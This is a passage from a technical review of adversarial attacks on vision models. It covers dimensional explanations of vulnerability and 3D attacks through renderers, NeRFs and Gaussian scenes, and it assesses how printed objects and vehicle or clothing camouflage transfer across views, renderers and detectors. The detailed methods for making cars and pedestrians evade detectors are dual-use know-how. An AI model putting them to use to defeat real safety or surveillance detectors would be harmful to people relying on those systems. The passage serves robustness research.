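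The formula overstates the effect of larger images. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that a layer with n inputs normally has weights proportional to 1/√n, which keeps its output at a reasonable size. The total change an attacker can make to the output then grows as √n. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the inputs and halves the typical weight, so the attack becomes twice as strong instead of four times as strong.

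They prove that this growth occurs in most standard network designs before training. In their experiments, it persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training but weakened when they penalised large gradients more strongly. A classifier's fragility therefore depends on how engineers train it as well as on image size.

### Attackers who control only some of the pixels

A 3D attacker can't usually change each pixel independently. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how much such a restriction costs. They ran PGD on 10,000 ImageNet photographs against the classifier ResNet-50, each time letting the attack change only a random selection of pixel values. The success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity:

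$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{d}{n}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where d is the number of values the attacker can change and p identifies the norm that limits the change. With the usual limit on each pixel value, the exponent 1/q is 1, so changing a tenth of the values by up to 8/255 works about as well as changing all of them by up to 0.8/255. With a limit on the L2 norm, the exponent is ½.

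Success dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. This threshold must depend on ε, by the same formula, so it is not a general rule. The success rates also include photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified before any attack, and its accuracy without an attack was only about 73%.

The same formula follows from a linear classifier, which supports Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against it. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at creases. The paper counted the creases between an image and its adversarial version, and found significantly more in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

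That conclusion seems too strong. A path can cross many creases and still rise fairly steadily, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear prediction closely matched the damage they measured. But curvature clearly has some effect, since PGD beats the single-step method. The linear argument probably explains why small changes can add up to a large effect, but not exactly how large.

It also indicates roughly how much freedom an attacker can lose and still succeed. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) looks for mutually perpendicular perturbations that each raise the loss enough to fool the model. To first order, if the best perturbation raises the loss s times as much as necessary, there can be up to s² of these. If s is 10, there can be up to 100, and a 3D attacker only needs a scene change that produces one of them.

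### The same argument with a renderer

Let J be the table of derivatives of every pixel value with respect to every scene parameter, and **g** the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Changing the parameters by **Δ** changes the image by approximately J**Δ**, and therefore the loss by **g**ᵀJ**Δ**. If each parameter can move by at most η, the largest possible gain is

$$\eta\,\lVert J^{\top}\mathbf g\rVert_1=\eta\sum_k\Big|\sum_i J_{ik}\,g_i\Big|$$

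where i runs over pixel values and k over scene parameters. (Degrees of rotation and units of colour have no common scale, so the attacker first rescales every parameter to make η its largest permitted change.)

One parameter's effects on different pixels can cancel in the inner sum, but the outer sum adds absolute values, so the contributions of different parameters cannot cancel. Suppose two pixels have gradients of +2 and −2. If one parameter brightens both equally, the attacker gains nothing by changing it. If two parameters control one pixel each, the attacker gains 4η by brightening the first pixel and darkening the second.

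This explains why millions of Gaussian parameters give an attacker more power than six camera numbers, even if each camera number has a larger effect. If the pixel gradients all have the same size and random signs, the inner sum for a parameter that changes M pixel values by c is proportional to c√M. Moving the camera changes all 150,528 values. If a typical Gaussian parameter changes only 30 values, each by a hundredth as much, then each camera number contributes about 7,100 times as much as each Gaussian parameter.

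But 100,000 Gaussians have 5.9 million parameters, or about 980,000 for each camera parameter, so their total gain in this example is about 140 times as large. The assumed sizes are illustrative, and many real Gaussians are hidden behind others and contribute nothing, but the Gaussians' total gain could be much smaller and still exceed the camera's.

The attacker can perturb 5.9 million parameters, but one view contains only 150,528 pixel values, so J**Δ** can have at most that many independent directions. The extra parameters produce larger changes to the image for the same η, but every pattern they produce could also be made by an attacker with full control of the pixels.

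All of this holds only for changes small enough that J and **g** stay roughly constant. That assumption is reasonable for small changes in colour but poor for a car that turns by 30 degrees. Pose searches find errors by varying only six numbers because the permitted poses change the image a great deal.

Godfrey and colleagues took their measurements on randomly chosen pixel values, whereas the directions available through a renderer are structured changes, such as patches of surface colour and moving edges. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of surface normals with lighting and material is closer to the 3D case, but those parameters also differed in how they affected the image, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of parameters.

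NeRFool's tests with more source views have a similar problem, because extra photographs also help the network. A cleaner experiment would attack the same Gaussian scene several times with the same η, changing all of its colour coefficients in one run, a random 10% in another and a random 1% in a third.

### Gradients from many views partly cancel

An attacker who wants the scene to fool a recogniser from many cameras has to average the gradients from all of them. Suppose making one Gaussian redder raises the recogniser's loss by 3 units in the front view and lowers it by 2 in the side view. An attack on the front view alone can gain 3 units by making the Gaussian redder, and an attack on the side view alone can gain 2 by making it less red, but an attack on the average of the two gains only 0.5.

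If the gradients from V views have similar sizes and an average correlation of ρ, the size of their average relative to a single view's gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(V-1)\rho}{V}}$$

With 100 views and unrelated gradients, the attacker keeps a tenth of the first-order gain. If the gradients have a correlation of 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.33 for 100 views and is still 0.32 for 1,000. Even a weak correlation therefore stops the gain from shrinking towards zero as views are added. The remaining gain comes from what the views have in common, such as a pattern that causes recognition errors from every side.

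The number of parameters matters more when an attack covers many views than when it covers one. Forty views of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 6 million pixel values, slightly more than the 5.9 million parameters of 100,000 Gaussians. With that many views or more, the attacker cannot control every pixel of every view independently. In practice, the limit comes much sooner because neighbouring views show the same surfaces. View-dependent colour in Gaussian scenes reduces this problem by letting a surface have different colours in different views.

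### Perceptual manifolds

A newer theory locates the problem in the set of images that a network accepts as a given object. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March, call this set the network's perceptual manifold. For a class c and images with D pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathrm{PM}=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

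where p(c | x) is the network's confidence that image x belongs to class c. The manifold for "cat" contains photographs of cats, but also any patch of noise that the network labels a cat with more than 90% confidence.

The sampling procedure starts from an image of random noise and takes gradient steps that raise the network's confidence in "cat", clipping the pixels to the valid range after each step. It stops once the confidence passes 90%. This resembles a targeted PGD attack with no perturbation budget.

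They then estimate the dimension of the resulting set of samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λ of the samples' covariance matrix, which measure how widely the samples spread in each of a set of perpendicular directions:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Four equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 4. If one is ten times as large as each of the other three, the ratio is 169/103, or about 1.6, because most of the spread lies along one direction.

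The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a surface of dimension d, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2 to the power 1/d, which is 1.41 on a flat sheet, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so it gives only lower bounds for the networks.

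The table shows the participation ratios for the networks' manifolds and for natural photographs of the same kinds of thing.

| Network | Pixel values | Network's manifold | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
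| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the neighbour method gave a dimension of at least 500 for the manifold and about 20 for photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues describe the mismatch as exponential. They argue that the network's "cat" manifold fills so much of image space that any picture of a dog or an aeroplane lies very close to it.

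CLIP outputs a similarity between an image and a text instead of a confidence, so the threshold was a similarity of at least 0.6. Natural images typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption, and white noise scores about 0.25. The CLIP manifold for "cat" therefore leaves out most real photographs of cats, which makes the comparison less direct than it looks. A string of random letters produced a manifold as large as those of meaningful captions, and the samples for both looked like noise.

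### Robust networks have smaller manifolds

If the theory is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%, and found a clear negative correlation between robust accuracy and dimension. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250, far above the roughly 10 of natural photographs. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

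Random starting images also lay farther from the manifolds of robust networks. The squared distance was about 600 for the manifolds with the lowest dimensions and fell towards zero for those with the highest. For one class, trucks, the researchers also started from natural photographs of other things and found slightly shorter distances with the same pattern.

Samples looked like real objects only when the dimension was low. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from manifolds with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another, with 43% robust accuracy and ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, produced nothing recognisable.

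The experiments don't show whether lower dimension makes the networks more robust, because nobody trained these networks to reduce the dimension of their manifolds. Adversarial training might prevent small, noisy changes from affecting the output, and the lower dimension might be a result of that. Training networks directly for lower dimension and then attacking them would be a better test.

The estimates of dimension describe how widely a set of samples spreads. In the strict mathematical sense, even the most robust network's manifold has 3,072 dimensions. A network's confidence varies continuously with the pixels, so any image inside the manifold can change slightly in all 3,072 directions and remain inside. The same holds for people, who still see a cat when faint noise covers the photograph.

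The starting point affects this spread. Uniform random noise has a participation ratio equal to the number of pixel values, so if gradient ascent reaches "cat" after moving only a short distance, the samples keep almost all of the noise's spread. A participation ratio of 3,060 therefore mainly shows that nearly every noise image is close to an image the network confidently labels a cat. That is worrying, but the ratio doesn't measure how much of the volume of image space the network would label a cat.

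### How close is a large manifold?

Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the link between dimension and distance with a simple model. They replace the manifold with a randomly placed ellipsoid of dimension d, and approximate the expected squared distance from a random image as

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. For D = 3,072, it is about 509 at d = 20 but only 2 at d = 3,060.

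The second term covers the remaining distance if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image. In the paper's simulation, the radii vary evenly between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. At d = 3,072, the second term is about 11, but the paper reports a distance of about 50. The discrepancy seems to arise because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which leaves out the effect of its short axes. A calculation that keeps the unequal radii gives about 50.

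A perturbation of 8/255 in every pixel value has a squared length of only about 3, so an attacker could reach the manifold if the distance were the first term alone, but not at the full distance of 50. The model explains why distance falls as dimension rises, but it doesn't show that attacks of the usual size must succeed. The measurements on real networks are better evidence for that.

All of these experiments change pixels directly. A scene attack can only produce images that the renderer can output, so a huge manifold in pixel space may contain few images that any version of the scene could create. Researchers could add a renderer to the same sampling method, start from random scene parameters and stop when the recogniser becomes confident. Measuring the spread of the resulting scenes would show how much of the mismatch remains when the images must be rendered.

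### Explanations that rely less on dimension

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers learn faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. When they trained networks on adversarial images labelled with the attacker's chosen wrong class, the networks still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. An attack might therefore get a car classified as a bench by adding the faint patterns that usually accompany benches. This would also help explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn some of the same patterns.

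Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks shrink the whole perceptual manifold rather than just ignoring particular patterns. This objection is not decisive, because a network that ignored thousands of faint patterns would respond to far fewer directions, which could lower its measured dimension.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the angle of the boundary between classes. Suppose the training images of two classes lie at x = 1 and x = −1 and hardly vary from 0 in a second direction, y. The boundary x = 0 is a distance of 1 from each image. The boundary x + 20y = 0 separates the training images just as well, but a change of only 0.05, almost entirely in y, can move an image across it.

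This example needs only two dimensions, so adversarial examples do not require high dimension. But high dimension gives the boundary more ways to tilt, because photographs barely vary along most directions in pixel space.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, picture natural images as a thin sheet in pixel space. They suggest that training first moves the class boundary close to the whole sheet, then bends it into shallow dimples so that each training image is just on the correct side. A short step off the sheet then crosses the boundary. But Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier work that found adversarial examples on the sheet too, and ordinary camera positions also produce errors. A renderer that could only produce natural-looking images would therefore offer less protection than this model implies.

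These accounts are largely compatible. Faint patterns may explain which directions a classifier responds to, a tilted or dimpled boundary may explain why small steps in those directions cause errors, and the linear argument may explain how many small changes combine. For a 3D attack, the important question is which of those directions the renderer can reproduce.

### When gradient ascent produces a real object

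Text-to-3D generation provides a useful comparison, because it uses the same gradients to build recognisable objects. Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, optimise a NeRF from random cameras so that CLIP matches its renderings to a caption. With **p** as the camera pose and θ as the NeRF's weights, they minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}=-\,\mathbf e_{\text{image}}(I(\theta,\mathbf p))^{\top}\mathbf e_{\text{text}}$$

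where the two vectors **e** are CLIP's numerical summaries of the rendering and the caption. A targeted attack on CLIP could use exactly this loss.

When used alone, the CLIP loss produces scenes that CLIP scores highly but that look wrong to people. Half-transparent clumps float near the camera, matter fills the whole view, and shapes do not match the caption even when the textures do. The renderer and the NeRF's smooth structure are therefore not enough to make an adversarial search produce real objects.

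Jain and colleagues made it harder for the search to reach a high score through tricks. They reward transparency, up to an average of 88% of light passing through the scene, so the object can't fill the view. They also place random noise, checkerboards or textures behind the object. Against a plain background, the optimisation can spread a thin haze that raises the CLIP score, but a changing background shows through the haze and disrupts this. They also confine the object to a cube.

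To measure the results, they rendered each object from a new angle and checked whether a second CLIP model picked the correct caption. A simple NeRF scored 31.4%. After several changes that did not help, the score was 25.8%, and the transparency reward alone lowered it to 23.7%. Adding random backgrounds raised it to 44.1%, a better network design raised it to 52.0%, and the cube raised it to 65.4%.

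The range of camera directions also mattered. When it was narrow, the optimisation tended to produce flat objects, like billboards, that looked right from the front and poor from the side. Cameras all around the object gave the most convincing shapes. The cancellation described earlier helps here, because averaging over cameras and backgrounds weakens patterns that depend on exact pixels and keeps what works in every rendering.

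Even the improved objects were partly fitted to the model used to optimise them. The table gives the share of correct captions for objects optimised against one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and for real photographs.

| Model that picks the caption | Generated objects | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, used for the optimisation | 93.5% | 79.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 59.8% | 77.1% |
| LiT ViT-B/32, trained on different data | 35.6% | 75.2% |

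The generated objects scored higher than real photographs on the model they were optimised for but did much worse on the other two. Some of the optimisation therefore went into features that raised the score only on the first model, as in an adversarial attack.

Lee and Chang (2022) examined the tricks more systematically in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, using a scene stored as a grid of small cells. Without random changes to the renderings, the results were noisy and incoherent. With the changes but without a term encouraging matter near the centre, the scene stayed empty because the gradients were close to zero. A gradient through a renderer can therefore produce noise, an empty scene or an object, depending on the other terms in the loss.

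Using a larger CLIP model by itself did not help. ViT-L/14, the largest tested, produced very noisy objects, perhaps because adversarial images are easier to find in a larger model. Combining it with a smaller CLIP model gave finer detail than either alone for some captions, though a pizza came out worse. An image had to score well with both models, which again leaves fewer shortcuts. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from looking at a handful of examples.

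Lee and Chang also compared two ways of storing the grid. The first optimises every cell's density and colour directly. A grid of 100 cells on each side would require 4 million numbers. The second uses two small neural networks, with fewer than 100,000 weights in total, to predict the same values from each cell's position. A jar of honey came out whole with the networks but incomplete with the direct grid. A CLIP model not used in the optimisation matched the networks' objects to their captions in 88.2% of cases and the direct grid's in 83.0%.

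A likely reason is that each network weight affects many cells at once, which makes it harder to produce a pattern that suits only a few pixels. But the number of parameters does not reliably predict the score. Dream Fields uses about 280,000 weights, far fewer than such a grid would have, yet it scored only 59.8% in the same test.

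## Do the attacks survive new views, renderers, models and printing?

Adversarial objects usually keep working under changes that the attacker sampled while computing them, such as new camera angles within a known range. Other changes weaken them more. For example, an object that fools one classifier almost every time may hardly ever fool another. Many attacks have survived printing, but mostly on toy-sized objects and often against the same recogniser that the attacker used to compute them.

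### Averaging over cameras, lights and printing errors

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which is still the usual way to prepare an attack for such changes. The attacker optimises a texture for its average effect over many random renderings:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y'\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\rVert\big]$$

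Here x is the original texture, x′ the altered one and y′ the target label. Each t renders a texture as an image under a random combination of pose, distance, lighting, printing error and camera noise, and T is the distribution of t. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises visible changes. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see.

For a fixed pose and lighting, every pixel is a weighted sum of texture colours, so the rendering is t(x′) = Mx′ + b, where the matrix M determines which texture colours each pixel shows and b is the background. Each step of the attack averages the loss over 40 renderings, at least eight of them in new poses. Adv3D, described earlier, similarly averages over car poses and street photographs.

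The ranges have to be wide because even good colour 3D printers are inaccurate. Athalye and colleagues let each colour channel vary by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3 and shift by up to 0.15 up or down, so a red value of 0.5 could print as anything from about 0.2 to 0.8. A change of 8/255, or 0.03, is much smaller than this error, but the error affects the whole object together, so a pattern that depends on contrast between neighbouring patches can survive it. Wider ranges generally require larger changes to the texture.

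"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested attacks on ten simulated objects, with 20 random target labels each. On average, the classifier Inception-v3 gave the target label in 83.4% of random poses. The paper also tested a 3D-printed turtle with "rifle" as its target and a 3D-printed baseball with "espresso", using 100 photographs of each from many sides. Inception-v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, something else wrong in 31 and a baseball in 10. Inception-v3 always recognised unaltered prints of both objects.

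The turtle's other wrong labels included "revolver" and "holster", so the texture probably contains features that the classifier associates with guns in general. The experiment is strong evidence that an attack can survive printing and a moving camera, but it covers only two objects, and they were tested on the same classifier that was used to compute the textures.

### New views

Xiao and colleagues measured how well MeshAdv's adversarial shapes work from new camera angles. They optimised each shape for 5, 10 or 15 views, then tested it on 20 new views from the same range of angles around the object. The table gives the success rate of targeted attacks.

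| Views attacked | 45° to 60° | 35° to 70° | 15° to 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

More views help, partly because the gaps between them are smaller, but a wider range of angles makes the attack harder. Five views over 15 degrees, ten over 35 and fifteen over 60 are all roughly 3 to 4 degrees apart, yet success falls from 67% to 58% to 48%. As the range widens, a single shape has to fool the classifier from more varied directions, whose gradients partly cancel, as described earlier. The widest range still covers only a sixth of a full circle. NeRFool's perturbed photographs likewise carried over to new views only when Fu and colleagues sampled many target views.

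An average can also hide a few viewpoints from which the attack nearly always fails. Lou and colleagues found that three camouflage attacks based on EOT failed at similar camera angles, and attribute this to the car's shape and its unpainted parts. Their own attack, R-PGA, keeps a running average s_i of the loss for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and samples combination i with probability

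$$P(c_i)=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how strongly the sampling favours difficult cases. With τ = 1 and four combinations scoring 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the hardest gets 43% of the samples instead of 25%. In simulation, going back to uniform sampling raised the detectors' mean average precision from 0.068 to 0.097. Removing the separate model of lighting and material raised it to 0.126, so a realistic renderer mattered more than the choice of views.

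### New renderers

Two renderers can produce different images of the same object under the same camera and lighting because they compute shadows, reflections and edges differently. Xiao and colleagues computed their adversarial shapes with the *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, then rendered them in Mitsuba, a slower program that also simulates light bouncing between surfaces.

In Mitsuba, with the same camera and lighting settings, about 60% of the altered meshes still caused a wrong label. The rate ranged from 32% to 83% depending on the classifier and the target label. Very few meshes still produced the target label. The comparison doesn't include unaltered meshes rendered in Mitsuba, so some of these errors may come from the change of renderer alone.

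Xiao and colleagues also considered an attacker who doesn't know the camera or lighting of the final scene. This attacker has the mesh S, a Mitsuba image I′ that contains it, and a mask M marking the object's pixels. They first estimate the camera P by matching the object's outline, then the lighting L by matching its brightness:

$$\hat P=\arg\min_P\lVert R_{\text{mask}}(S,P)-M\rVert^2,\qquad \hat L=\arg\min_L\lVert M\circ(R(S,\hat P,L)-I')\rVert^2$$

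R is the differentiable renderer, R_mask is the outline it draws, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel so that only the object's pixels are included. The attacker then optimises the shape under these estimates and renders the result in Mitsuba.

The lighting estimate uses five distant lamps and a uniform background light, which can't reproduce light reflected from nearby objects. The attack therefore adds small random changes to both estimates during optimisation, much like EOT over a narrow range. In one scene, the classifier labelled an altered aeroplane a hammerhead shark. In another, an altered rabbit figurine made YOLOv3 miss a chair. These examples show that targeted transfer between renderers is possible, but without a success rate, they don't show how often it works.

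### New models, and the TT3D attack

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, tested all four kinds of transfer with one attack, TT3D. They first reconstruct an object from a few photographs as a grid-based NeRF, which stores lists of features in a 3D grid and uses a small network to turn them into colours. From this NeRF they extract a mesh. The colour of a vertex at position **v** is

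$$\mathbf c(\mathbf v)=M_{\text{tex}}\big(G_{\text{tex}}(\mathbf v;\Theta_G);\Theta_M\big)$$

where G_tex looks up the features and M_tex is the network. An ordinary mesh attack changes the vertex colours directly. TT3D changes the grid features Θ_G and the network weights Θ_M, then recomputes the colours. It moves the vertices directly, because changing the geometry through the NeRF would badly deform the object.

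The loss combines the classifier's error on the target label, averaged over random views, with penalties for visible changes, displaced vertices and rough surfaces. Before printing, Huang and colleagues convert the colours into an ordinary texture image.

They optimised objects against either ResNet-101 or DenseNet-121, then tested each set on that classifier and on ten others. The table gives the average share of images that received the target label. The digital rows cover 100 objects and the printed row covers ten for each of the two classifiers.

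| Attack and images | ResNet-101 | Ten others | DenseNet-121 | Ten others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct changes to the mesh, original renderer | 99.9% | 3.3% | 99.1% | 2.2% |
| TT3D, original renderer | 89.0% | 65.4% | 96.7% | 51.1% |
| TT3D, MeshLab | 60.7% | 48.7% | 74.7% | 39.2% |
| TT3D, Blender | 83.9% | 47.9% | 88.8% | 35.3% |
| TT3D, printed | 83.1% | 51.6% | 82.4% | 38.1% |

Changing the mesh directly worked slightly better than TT3D on the classifier under attack but almost never worked on another classifier. TT3D probably transfers better because each grid feature or network weight it changes affects many vertices at once, the same explanation suggested earlier for Lee and Chang's voxel grids.

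The gap is likely smaller than it appears in the table, because Huang and colleagues placed no limit on colour changes in the direct attack, so it could cover the objects in noise. A smoothness penalty might have improved its transfer.

TT3D's textures also contain recognisable shapes and patterns. A detector that searches for objects named in text found the target in 76.9% of renderings, and captions generated by an image-captioning model mentioned it for 32.3%. The textures may therefore show features of the target that people could also notice. The attack lowered the PSNR of the renderings from 39.0 dB for the unaltered reconstruction to 28.0 dB, but the paper has no human study of whether people would still see the original object.

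With the ResNet-101 objects, attack success on the ten other classifiers fell by about a quarter, from 65.4% to about 48%, in both MeshLab and Blender. Huang and colleagues report no significant loss between renderers, which seems too generous given this drop.

The printed test used 20 objects. Each was filmed on three backgrounds by circling it with a phone, with 200 frames recorded per circle, for a total of 12,000 images. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the sample size is better thought of as 20 objects than as 12,000 images. Still, an ordinary object would rarely receive a randomly chosen target label by accident, so the success rates are good evidence that the attack survived printing.

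### Camouflage for vehicles

Vehicle camouflage has a simpler goal, since the attacker only needs a detector to miss the car. *FCA* (2021) optimises a texture for a car's whole body against YOLOv3. It draws the car in a differentiable renderer and pastes it into street images from the driving simulator CARLA. On four detectors not used in the optimisation, the share of correct detections fell from 82–92% to 29–34%.

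These results did not hold up well in another group's tests. *RAUCA* (2024) tested FCA's published texture on a car in CARLA under 16 combinations of sunlight and fog. YOLOv3's average precision was 0.70 for a normal car, 0.62 for one with a random pattern and 0.56 for one with FCA's pattern. Faster R-CNN's average precision was 0.65 for both patterns. *RAUCA* attributes this to FCA's renderer being unable to reproduce weather and shadows on the car.

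Two attacks that came between them, DTA (2022) and ACTIVE (2023), use a neural network to imitate the simulator's lighting, but they wrap the pattern around the car less accurately. RAUCA starts from an accurate rendering x and corrects its lighting:

$$x_{\text{ren}}=A\circ x+B$$

A network predicts the maps A and B from an image of a white car in the same scene. In fog, for example, A can reduce the contrast of the pattern and B can add grey. On five detectors not used for the optimisation, RAUCA lowered the mean average precision from 0.80 to 0.43. A random pattern lowered it to 0.67, so about a third of the apparent transfer between models does not require gradients.

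The Gaussian-based R-PGA did better in simulation. Its camouflage, also computed on YOLOv3, lowered the mean average precision of five other detectors from 0.65 to 0.08. It had much less effect on two stronger models, GLIP (0.94 to 0.67) and DINO (0.90 to 0.74). Lou and colleagues describe both as effectively compromised, but scores that high do not seem to support this.

One way to improve transfer is to optimise against several detectors at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, studied how to choose them, using the cosine similarity of their gradients g_a and g_b with respect to the texture:

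$$S=\frac{\langle g_a,g_b\rangle}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

If S is close to 1, the second detector adds little new information. If S is strongly negative, the two gradients mostly cancel when added. They therefore choose detectors for which S falls between these extremes, and realign the conflicting parts of the gradients before combining them. They argue that differentiable rendering has largely closed the gap between simulation and the physical world, so the main remaining obstacle is transfer between models.

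### From the simulator to a toy car

Photographs of model cars cast doubt on how far that gap has closed. Lou and colleagues printed six camouflage patterns and stuck them on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. The patterns were DTA, ACTIVE, R-PGA, GRAC (2025), GCAC, from *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), and RAUCA-E2E, an extension of RAUCA. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) had matched RAUCA-E2E's simulated paint to the material it would be printed on. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision.

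| Camouflage | Simulated car | Model car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.913 |
| DTA | 0.346 | 0.833 |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.328 |
| GCAC | 0.121 | 0.562 |
| GRAC | 0.152 | 0.627 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.112 | 0.345 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.284 |

The simulated images included fog, darkness and views from directly overhead, so YOLOv3 often missed even the unpainted car. The scores in the two columns are therefore hard to compare directly, but the rankings can be compared. GCAC and GRAC beat ACTIVE in the simulator but did much worse than it on the model car. The 6.12-point lead quoted earlier for R-PGA in physical tests is its lead over RAUCA-E2E. Its lead over ACTIVE, the strongest competitor, was 4.4 points.

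In *RAUCA*'s own photographs of 1:12 models of an Audi E-Tron, YOLOv3 scored 0.770 with no camouflage, 0.339 with DTA, 0.231 with ACTIVE and 0.195 with RAUCA. The camouflage worked better in these photographs than in the simulator, and the paper suggests that the chosen camera positions were easier to attack. DTA scored 0.339 here but 0.833 in Lou and colleagues' photographs, which shows how much the results depend on the model car, the printing and the camera positions. Neither group photographed a car with a random pattern.

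### How large are the physical tests?

The table compares the size of the main tests with printed objects.

| Test | Objects | Photographs or frames | Recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Turtle and baseball | 100 per object | 1, used for the optimisation |
| *FCA* | Toy car | 144 per camouflage | 4, none used for the optimisation |
| Huang and colleagues | 20 printed objects | 600 per object | 11, including the one used for the optimisation |
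| *RAUCA* | 1:12 model cars | 552 per camouflage | 1, used for the optimisation |
| Lou and colleagues | 1:24 model car | About 1,200 per camouflage | 1, used for the optimisation |

FCA's test is more informative about unknown detectors than the later vehicle tests because it covers more detectors, although the later tests have many more photographs. Three of FCA's four detectors found the painted toy car in only 24% to 29% of photographs, while the fourth, YOLOv5, found it in 65%.

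The newest physical results are mostly about clothing. *AdvTiles* (August 2026) compared three outfits on pedestrians indoors and outdoors. Its pattern hid the wearer in more than 90% of cases from most viewing angles around a full circle, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *VFACamou* (June 2026) designs clothing to evade detection by drones and reports stable results in physical tests.

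*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (March 2026) edits images directly, without a 3D model of the car. In its physical test, the edited images were projected onto 3D-printed scenes and photographed from close to the projector to minimise perspective distortion. Every attack succeeded, but because of the few samples and the choice of camera position, the test provides little evidence about other views.

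### Which kind of transfer is strongest?

Attacks survive new views best, provided the attacker samples the range of views in advance. The classifier under attack gave TT3D's objects the target label in 89% to 97% of random views, and Athalye and colleagues' turtle kept most of its effect when photographed from many sides. Shape attacks are less reliable. MeshAdv's success rate was 48% over a range of only 60 degrees.

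The attacks transfer least well to new models, where results also vary the most. Success on other classifiers ranged from about 3% for direct mesh changes to 65% for TT3D, and AdvSplat's perturbed photographs also transferred poorly between reconstruction networks. TT3D's success rate usually fell less when the renderer changed than when the classifier did, but the evidence on renderers comes mainly from two papers, and MeshAdv's targeted attacks almost never worked in a different renderer.

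Printing alone does not stop these attacks. Printed objects have been tested much less thoroughly against unfamiliar models, especially for vehicles. All the cars in the table were toys or scale models. Lou and colleagues tested GLIP and DINO, the two detectors that best resisted their camouflage, only in simulation.

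## What does such an attack show about a system's robustness?

A successful attack proves that a system can fail under the test conditions, but a failed attack doesn't prove the system is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded. Neither result shows how often the system would fail in ordinary use, or whether a wrong label would make a car brake or swerve.

### What success and failure establish

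Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For n test inputs,

$$\frac1n\sum_i\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for all}\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\big]\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big]$$

The left side is the true robust accuracy. On the right, δᵢ is the perturbation the attack found for input i. The symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

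Running several attacks can tighten this upper bound, because an input counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. In the earlier example, PGD broke 60 of the 90 car images that a classifier recognised, which put the bound at 30%. Suppose a second attack breaks 55 of the 90. The bound stays at 30% if PGD had already broken all 55, but falls to 10% if the two attacks together break 80. Salvatore and colleagues compute the bound with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

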